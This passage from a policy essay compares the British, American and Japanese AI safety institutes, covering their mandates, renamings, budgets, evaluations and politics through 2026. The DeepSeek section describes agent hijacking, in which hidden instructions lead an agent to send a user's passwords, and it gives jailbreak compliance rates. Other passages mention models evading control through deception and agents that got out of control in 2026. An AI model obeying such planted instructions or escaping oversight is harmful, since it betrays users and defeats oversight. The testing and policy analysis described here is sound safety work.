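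The position is similar after a test. If the institute found that a model was dangerous, it could tell the developer, the prime minister and the public. Narayan's message to developers was "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this was an appeal they could ignore. Burnham's response to the letter in November also appealed to companies, asking them to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

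Several people outside government want to go further. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain and create powers of monitoring and control. The MP Alex Sobel took the bill to Parliament in September 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused to support it but left room for narrower measures on national security. A separate "kill-switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was meant to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. Its sponsor urged the House of Lords to take it up in an opinion piece for PoliticsHome, but conceded that such a power had limits and would not solve the deeper problem of systems more capable than the people trying to control them.

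The journalist Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. Another journalist, Woollacott (2026), asked in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* whether the October pledges went far enough.

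The government's main legislative response so far is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before the House of Lords. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres and managed IT providers into scope, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are also considering how to cover near misses and the risk of losing control of AI. These obligations would fall mainly on organisations that an AI system might harm, such as hospitals. Companies that build the models used in attacks would have no new duty to let the institute examine those models beforehand.

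The disagreement is partly about how companies would react to compulsion. They now show the institute unreleased models and discuss the models' weaknesses, perhaps more freely than they would with a body that could fine them. If the institute gained legal powers, companies might share only what the law required, and some might launch later in Britain or not at all. Britain could instead give another body the power to demand access and delay a release, using the institute's evidence, but companies would know where the evidence was going and might still be less frank. That loss of frankness was easier to avoid in 2023, when Sunak could say that Britain did not yet understand the technology well enough to regulate it. The institute has now spent three years studying the technology, and its directors have told the prime minister that oversight may fall behind. More testing could make that warning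 more precise, but somebody would still need the authority to act on it.

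## United States: one centre under three names

The United States has renamed its AI safety body twice in three years. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies.

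The budget has also stayed at about $10 million a year since 2024. Because the host and budget stayed the same, they cannot explain why the mandate changed, but they may explain what the three versions have in common.

| | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry test, use and secure commercial AI | Unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
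| Threats named | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Unchanged |
| Relation to companies | Voluntary testing agreements and a research consortium | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government | Unchanged |
| View of foreign AI | Cooperation with allied institutes, little about rival models | Rival models may hide backdoors or spread foreign influence, and foreign rules may burden American firms | Unchanged |

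The mandate changed in 2025, then, and the vocabulary changed in 2026.

### A safety institute in a standards agency

Much of the vision behind all three versions is older than the institute. In February 2019, Donald Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order is one of the fourteen texts that Bareis and Katzenbach studied. In it, he called for technical breakthroughs, fewer barriers to testing and using AI, public trust in the technology, and protection of American advances from rival states, and he told NIST to plan the federal government's work on technical standards for AI. Congress then asked NIST for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it in January 2023.

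By that time NIST was the obvious place to put an American AI safety body, with voluntary guidance as its main output. The 2019 vision could explain both, but so could NIST's ordinary work as a standards agency.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. He gave NIST several jobs, including writing guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and developing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The rest of the order covered discrimination, privacy, workers, consumers and the government's own use of AI.

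Biden also defined a class of powerful models that might pose serious risks to security or public safety, such as models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Companies developing the most powerful of these models had to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It was separate from the institute's voluntary work.

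The order did not create the institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it two days later in London, while there for the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department said the institute would help NIST carry out the new duties. The department wanted standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and places where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms.

In her speech Harris widened the meaning of "existential" risk. She accepted that AI might help people make biological weapons or launch huge cyberattacks, but asked whether it was not also existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit images, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Britain's ministers also included bias in their institute's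 founding paper, but none of them made it as central to the case for an institute.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, published the institute's strategic vision in May 2024, during the AI summit in Seoul. Its two principles were that AI will bring benefits only if it is safe and that safety depends on science. The institute would therefore advance that science, spread good practice, and support organisations working on AI safety. Scientists had no agreed ways to measure what advanced models could do or how well safeguards worked, and NIST had spent more than a century developing measurements for other industries.

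This approach treated measurement as neutral. Companies can use a regulator's test methods without accepting its aims, and campaigners don't need to trust companies if anyone can repeat the tests. The approach fits Jasanoff's account of American civic epistemology in *Designs on Nature*, which describes a public that expects officials to defend their decisions with numbers and formal analysis, partly because opponents will challenge them in court. The British institute, by contrast, asks the public to rely more on the judgement of its experts.

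The institute's tests were narrower in scope than its founding documents. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, looking mainly at biology, cyberattacks and software development. The tests did not cover Harris's examples of faulty benefits decisions and biased policing.

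Biden had already narrowed the instructions in a national security memorandum of October 2024. He made the institute the government's main contact for developers who wanted voluntary safety tests, and told it to test whether at least two frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, before their release if possible. It was also to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. Apart from this concern with autonomy, the memorandum was close to the testing mandate that Trump's officials wrote eight months later.

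### Opportunity instead of safety

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order and with it the duty to report test results. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, he called for systems free of "ideological bias". He did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, but its director left within weeks.

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the new administration's vision at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and would not become a tool of censorship, that the administration would avoid rules that might kill the industry, and that workers would share in the gains.

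Vance did not dismiss every concern about safety, but he thought "hand-wringing about safety" would make the United States fall behind countries that built power stations and chip factories. He was also suspicious of large technology companies that asked for safety regulation, because the rules might protect them from smaller competitors, so he trusted private innovation most when it came from firms that were not yet established.

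Foreign AI was the danger he described most vividly. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power, and that countries that bought their cheap technology would let an authoritarian master into their information infrastructure. He had in mind the earlier spread of subsidised Chinese surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

Vance publicly presented this vision to heads of government, and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. He spoke nearly four months before his government renamed the institute, so the speech could have helped cause the change. But he never mentioned the institute, and one speech cannot show how many Americans shared his view.

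The first changes appeared in March 2025, when NIST sent a revised agreement to members of the institute's research consortium, which included companies, universities and campaign groups. The agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. He said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed centre would evaluate and strengthen American AI while keeping it secure. The old institute had issued only voluntary guidance, which seems unlikely to have limited anyone, so Lutnick was probably attacking the Biden administration's AI policy as a whole.

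According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Biden's memorandum had used nearly the same phrase about testing models for safety, security and trustworthiness, while Lutnick's version was about "harnessing and securing the potential" of the technology.

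He gave the centre six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security;
- compare American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses, including hidden backdoors, and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
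- work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence officials on evaluation methods and tests;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards.

Half of these tasks concern foreign countries. The first, second and fifth would have suited the AI Safety Institute, and a standards agency would have done the first under any president. The sixth, lobbying against other countries' regulation, was not part of evaluating models, and neither the budget nor any statute required it. But Vance had complained in Paris about European rules on American technology companies, and a task like this is easier to predict from the national vision of AI than from the host agency.

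Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws or helps someone plan an experiment with a pathogen. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would escape human control, so the wording tends to lower the priority of that risk without excluding it. Researchers have measured discrimination in deployed systems for years, so its absence from the list reflects political priorities more than standards of evidence.

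The White House gave the centre more work in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The centre would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, help federal agencies run their own tests, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan also included the centre in a defence research programme on how models produce their answers (interpretability) and how to control AI systems. The plan therefore still included work relevant to loss of control, although this was not among the centre's six tasks.

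Two other instructions were more plainly ideological. Officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. They also told the centre to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted the United States to lead in AI. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order signed that December, Trump linked leadership in AI to American "dominance across many domains" and accused Biden of trying to paralyse the industry. The two presidents disagreed more about what might endanger that lead. Biden worried about accidents, misuse and public distrust of AI, while Trump worried about regulation and China.

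Biden's position is closer to the promise of containment that Jasanoff and Kim found in American nuclear policy. Lutnick's statement retains little of that promise.

### Testing DeepSeek

The clearest product of the centre's new mandate was an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed American investors that January. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, examining performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them built for the purpose.

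The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of OpenAI's smaller models matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model at a 35 percent lower cost on average.

The security results were much further apart. One test involved agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. A hijacked agent might open an email and obey a hidden command to send its user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for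 the American models.

The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick credited the AI Action Plan for the evaluation and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

An institute with the 2023 mandate would probably have run the hijacking and jailbreaking tests. Their results are useful to any company or government considering building on DeepSeek's models, whatever its view of the Trump administration. The centre's third task was to assess whether America was winning, and cost and downloads matter to that question, though they are not risks.

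The test for Communist Party narratives is the best evidence that the mandate shaped the work. White House officials asked for it in July, and the centre published results in September. Nothing suggests that the numbers were wrong. DeepSeek operates under Chinese censorship law, and a foreign ministry or a broadcaster might reasonably want to know how much this affects the model's answers. But the centre measured only one government's line. It found that DeepSeek leaned towards Beijing, and did not test how often American models repeat misleading claims that suit Washington.

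Measurement is only partly neutral, since a benchmark can be accurate and repeatable even though politicians chose what it would measure. The action plan had explicitly requested the narrative test. The comparison as a whole probably has a simpler explanation, which is that DeepSeek's sudden success would have made any American government curious.

The centre continued to evaluate Chinese models. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

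### The order to say "super intelligence"

The third name came from Trump himself. In late September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and no other consultation appears in the resulting order, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

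That order is Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, federal agencies must use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

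Trump also kept the old legal definition, so "super intelligence" includes whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had until 28 November to propose a new definition to Congress.

The centre's new name followed from this order. NIST's *Super intelligence* cites the order as the reason for changing its wording, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, so NIST adopted the name within two weeks of Trump signing the order. The order would have required only "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The actual name also puts innovation before standards and adds the word "advancing", so whoever chose it changed the emphasis too.

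The mandate stayed the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI" and a few small changes to the names of NIST units. The centre still concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, makes voluntary agreements with companies, and is tasked with looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems.

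American officials must now apply a term almost identical to "superintelligence" even to a spam filter. Most researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and fear of such AI is a main reason for wanting safety institutes.

Readers of American documents therefore can't tell from the term "SI systems" in NIST guidance how capable those systems are. The law firm's lawyers also expect problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

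Trump nevertheless gave a reason beyond marketing. He wrote in the order that as AI improves, it increasingly represents "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". He presented extreme capability as an American achievement, whereas the British institute's directors would soon present it as a danger.

Officials have spread the term ‘super intelligence’ quickly. In October the State Department applied it to emails, speeches, websites and job titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

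Outside government, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* uses "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways and may soon do so in every field. This is much closer to researchers' usage than to that of Trump's order, so even supporters of the new term disagree about what it covers. Two months of use, mostly by people instructed to use it, is too little to show that Americans share the vision behind it.

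### The work under the new names

The centre's work has changed more than its identical task lists of 2025 and 2026 suggest, but less than its changes of name suggest. NIST's list of the centre's recent work includes guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models and a study of how organisations monitor AI after deployment. An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, brings evaluation into decisions about which AI tools agencies use. The centre also conducted a joint exercise with the British AI Security Institute. Most of this is ordinary measurement science that Raimondo could have approved in 2024.

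Two documents from autumn 2026 are especially close to the original safety agenda. One is a draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift", open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using AI, and evaluators often measure it by comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. The other document sets out practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. Several companies had reported in 2026 that their agents had got out of control, some during tests, so this guidance probably covers part of what researchers used to call loss of control.

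A bigger change is that the centre has stopped publishing test results for particular models. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. Outsiders can use such results to judge both the models and the centre. The centre still publishes general guidance, as the two autumn documents show.

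The break fits poorly with the vision of measurement as neutral ground. NIST says that a better understanding of how these systems work lets companies "trust, adopt and export American SI", but foreign buyers can hardly base their trust on results that nobody outside the government has seen. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helps to make a pathogen would be dangerous, but the centre had published reports before.

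Meanwhile the government has asked companies for more access. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In the White House's text of the order, he attributed America's lead to the talent of its industry and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security problems.

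The order asks developers for about a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Most of the other instructions concern defence against cyberattacks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protection for national security systems, military networks and civilian government networks among the priorities.

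An administration that had attacked safety rules in 2025 was therefore asking in 2026 to inspect models before release. Its vision of AI had not visibly changed, since Trump repeated the main claims in the same document, but more capable models had increased the fear of cyberattacks. As in Britain, events seem to have influenced the centre's work more than the official vision did.

### A promise from the companies

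Trump also responded to the incidents of 2026 with a voluntary pact. On 29 September, the day he signed the order on terminology, he met technology executives at the White House and announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it with him.

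The companies promised internal controls to keep their systems behaving as intended, and quick repairs when something goes wrong. They also agreed to have external auditors check those controls and make sure models did not break into other systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Trump also promised a safety oversight board but did not say who would sit on it.

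Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. He took the same position in Paris in 2025, when he also warned that large companies might use safety rules to protect themselves. In 2026, however, his government let the largest of them promise to supervise themselves.

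Both Democratic and Republican administrations have relied on voluntary promises. Leading companies made safety commitments to Biden in 2023 and later shared models with the AI Safety Institute under voluntary agreements. Under Biden, a government institute took part in testing, and companies had a separate legal duty to report. The 2026 pact instead relies on private auditors, and the government has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

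The administration had a public testing body available but gave it no announced role in its main safety pact. The centre can still test models under its own agreements. A defender of the pact could argue that auditors can start work sooner than Congress can pass a law, and that companies have strong reasons to prevent another embarrassing incident.

### Closer to the White House

The centre's leadership has been unstable in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

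The White House has gradually taken a larger part in running the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Information. By October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy.

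In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these accounts agree on the direction, but the exact arrangement is uncertain because they depend on unnamed people.

Trump was also setting up other bodies alongside the centre. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he announced the force on 4 October. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) noted that the federal agency that specialises in protecting such infrastructure from cyberattacks has no visible part in the force. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,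 his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead.

The centre is small beside these ambitions. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, ABC News reported, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The comparison weakens the idea that a country's vision of leadership determines how much it spends on testing, since by that logic the United States should have had the larger institute under either president. A belief that private companies drive progress would better explain the small budget, but so would the ordinary difficulty of getting money from Congress for a new office. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. One good reason for a company to want a competent federal tester is that customers are more likely to believe the government than the company.

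Critics fear that White House control will politicise the centre's judgements on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials will soften findings that displease the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The worry is plausible because the White House both promotes American AI abroad and negotiates with the companies that make it. A finding that an American model was dangerous could embarrass it in both roles.

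Others reply that closeness to Trump could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It has had little of either as a minor office in the Commerce Department, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if nobody with authority hears it. Closeness seems to have helped the British institute, whose November warning letter was made public at the prime minister's request.

The American centre lacks that kind of protection because it has no permanent director who could write such a letter and it no longer releases its reports. The Associated Press draws a useful comparison with American car safety, where federal testers crash cars into walls and publish how each model performed. If the centre published its findings again, outsiders could look for signs that a result had been changed to suit the White House. Without publication, neither critics nor defenders of the new arrangement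 can show that they are right.

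## Japan: a coordinating body for a human-centred AI society

Eight years before it opened an AI safety institute, Japan's government described the society it wanted from AI. In January 2016 Shinzo Abe's cabinet adopted a five-year science and technology plan that introduced "Society 5.0", its name for the stage that would follow hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Sensors in homes, roads, factories and hospitals would collect data, AI would analyse it, and people would receive services based on the results, often from machines. Typical examples were robots in care homes and self-driving buses for villages where many residents were too old to drive. The government hoped Society 5.0 would keep the country comfortable and productive despite its ageing population and shrinking workforce.

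Society 5.0 meets most of the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary. Abe presented it at a technology fair in Hannover in 2017, the business federation Keidanren took up the slogan, and a later cabinet kept it in the next five-year plan. So government and large companies shared the vision, but it is less clear how many citizens did.

In March 2019 the government adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Its seven principles were human-centric use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The government also described how society should prepare for AI. For example, companies would base their strategies on AI, and people would digitise information in a form that AI could analyse. In this vision, safety mostly meant that people could trust AI in ordinary life.

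An institute based on these ideas should pay attention to AI in hospitals, homes and workplaces, and treat public distrust as a serious problem in itself. Japan's institute does both, but its host belongs to the industry ministry, which had its own reasons for wanting both.

### Ten ministries and thirty people

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Japan AI Safety Institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened on 14 February 2024. METI's founding announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), gives growing international interest in AI safety as the only reason for creating it. It mentions neither Society 5.0 nor Japan's ageing population.

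The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) put the institute inside one of its agencies, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which works on cybersecurity and runs national examinations for IT engineers. The institute's three provisional tasks, none of which required it to test a model, were to study standards for evaluating AI safety, study evaluation methods, and cooperate with its counterparts abroad, including the British and American institutes.

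The institute takes its direction from ten ministries and agencies, including the Cabinet Office, METI, the police and the defence ministry. They discuss policy in a liaison conference and a steering committee, according to Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The institute investigates evaluation methods and standards on the government's behalf, collects information on AI safety for Japanese companies and researchers, and represents Japan in technical discussions abroad. Its staff describe the aim as both addressing risks and driving innovation.

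The institute has five public research bodies as formal partners: two under METI, including IPA itself, two under the education and science ministry, and one under the communications ministry. This looks like a compromise between ministries that all had a claim to AI policy, which would explain the institute's coordinating role without reference to Society 5.0.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), describes the institute as a virtual organisation whose members work under different rules on handling information. It also says that the layers of governance make it hard to act quickly, and that limits on civil service pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 people, including part-timers, roughly the same as in January 2025. The report puts the British institute's staff at about 200. With so few people,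 writing guidance for others to use was a sensible choice for Japan's institute under any national vision.

### Pathogens and insults in the same test

The institute published its two main guides in September 2024, one on how to evaluate AI safety and the other on red teaming. It has revised both since. In Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the second version, the institute names six elements of AI safety:

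- human-centric use, which respects human rights and expands what people can do;
- safety, which means avoiding harm to life, body, property, mind and the environment;
- fairness, which means working to remove harmful bias and discrimination;
- privacy protection;
- security against tampering that would change or stop a system's behaviour;
- transparency, which includes making it possible to verify how a system works.

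The institute took these from the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the communications ministry had published in April 2024. It then derived ten "perspectives" for evaluators: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The institute's guidance is mainly for managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems.

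Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot for pharmacy customers. To check for toxic output, its testers prepare requests that the chatbot should not help with. The institute suggests two kinds of harmful material to test for. The first is information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism and other crimes, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second is material that might distress users, such as discriminatory language. For both kinds, the testers check whether the chatbot leaves the material out of its answer or refuses to respond. They may also calculate a toxicity score for its output.

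The same check covers requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen and requests for ethnic insults. Japan's institute links this check to human-centric use, safety and fairness. Under privacy, it suggests testing whether a system will give a stranger's name and address from a photograph of their face.

This is a reasonable test for the pharmacy company, which probably built its chatbot on someone else's model. It can't change what that model knows, but it can add filters and check that they work. The British institute's tests of dual-use capabilities instead assess how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards. A company's own testers would struggle to do this because they would need biologists to judge whether a partial answer was dangerous, and possibly access to secret information.

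The institute also limited the guide mainly to a system's direct effects on its users. The guide does cover weapons information, but its scope suits everyday harms, such as bias against the person using a chatbot, better than catastrophic ones. Most victims of a biological attack, for example, would never have used the system.

The red-teaming guide explains who should attack the system, when they should do it, how to plan and carry out the attacks, and how to draw up improvements afterwards. The institute tried the method on a prototype AI system and added detailed steps and sample reports in March 2025. This guide is also intended for companies, and the institute's contribution is to give them a procedure they can repeat.

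The older vision can be traced in these guides. The evaluation guide's definition of "human-centric" cites the 2019 principles for the rule that AI must not infringe fundamental human rights, which is better evidence of a link than a similar tone would be. But the other elements are hardly unique to Japan. Before and after the institute opened, Japanese and American officials compared the AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's risk framework. They found some differences of emphasis but no major difference in how the two documents used the main terms. If an American standards agency arrived at much the same list without a vision like Society 5.0, the list is weak evidence about Japan's imaginary.

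### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan promoted a similar idea of safety abroad through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in May 2023. In October the G7 agreed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They added a wider policy framework in December, the same month Kishida announced the institute. A "Friends Group" of supporting countries followed in May 2024.

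Under the code, developers should find and reduce risks throughout a system's life, test it before and after release, report publicly on what it can and can't do, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The listed risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, followed by bias, discrimination and threats to democracy. Developers who follow the code should also give priority to AI that helps in areas such as climate change, health and education. The code combines safety and usefulness in one programme, as Japan's domestic principles do, and companies are expected to cooperate voluntarily.

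In that sense, Japan used the process to promote Society 5.0 abroad. Japan was the chair, but the other G7 governments and the EU had to accept every line, so the text cannot be credited to a Japanese vision alone. The Biden administration and the British government were also worried about weapons and cyberattacks that year.

The process still gave the institute a national purpose. Its staff routinely begin their account of its origins with Hiroshima, before the Bletchley summit. In January 2026 the institute and the Cabinet Office held a "Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI", where officials from several countries discussed safety and Japanese companies presented their work. Such events are the public performance that Jasanoff's definition requires. A more practical motive is also visible, because if other countries accept guidelines that resemble Japan's, Japanese companies can sell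 to them without adapting to a foreign system.

### Safe AI that nobody wants

In 2025, Japan passed its first general AI law, whose title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technologies. It came fully into force on 1 September. The law set up a strategy headquarters in the cabinet and required a national AI plan. Officials may investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights, and may advise or guide companies. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no fines for those that do not. The institute provides technical help with the investigations, for example on deepfakes and copyright.

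The first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The institute now has the same aim, as its director, Akiko Murakami, made explicit in a presentation in May 2026. *JAI-Trust* (Murakami, 2026) describes guidance and other voluntary measures as a way to remove barriers to adopting AI. An institute with this aim succeeds when more people use AI, whereas the British institute was founded to prevent surprises.

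Much of the institute's recent work can be read as help for industry. In September 2025 it released free, open-source software that lets companies test their systems against the evaluation guide. About ten companies then joined a task force to improve it. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), a summary of the task force's work, warns of both unsafe AI developed and used without restraint and safe AI so inconvenient or expensive that nobody wants it. The second is a natural concern for an industry ministry, but few safety institutes would consider it as serious as the first.

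More than 30 organisations take part in the institute's working groups, which cover robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (certifying that a product or company meets a standard). The healthcare group worked with an alliance of digital health companies on an evaluation guide for their field, according to a presentation by Japan Research Institute (2026). The robotics group exhibited at an international robot fair. The conformity group has been studying how companies might certify AI, and its stated goal is to find a scenario in which Japan wins.

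Robots and healthcare are what one would expect from Society 5.0 in an ageing country. Japanese companies also hope to make money in both, and METI has promoted robots for decades. The treatment of disaster prevention slightly favours the ministry's influence as the explanation. In early 2025 the institute named industry, healthcare and disaster prevention as priority fields for the working groups. Disaster prevention fits Society 5.0 as well as healthcare does, and it matters greatly in a country with so many earthquakes, but a year later it had no group of its own. This may be because the institute tells the groups to choose uses of AI that are valuable to business.

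The steering committee's membership points the other way, because by March 2026 the health, agriculture and transport ministries had joined, and METI did not need them to write standards. These ministries are responsible for the hospitals, farms and roads where Society 5.0 was supposed to happen. But they also regulate the places where companies want to use AI, so a ministry trying to help those companies would have wanted them on the committee too.

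On this evidence, METI's industrial role explains more of the institute's daily work than the imaginary does. It accounts for the business readership, the free software, the certification studies and the concern with cost, while the imaginary accounts for the definition of "human-centric" and perhaps the choice of healthcare. The two are difficult to separate completely because METI helped to build Society 5.0. Since 2017 it had promoted "Connected Industries", its programme for linking machines, data and companies, as the industrial route to that society. METI's industrial focus may therefore be part of the vision that the state established years earlier.

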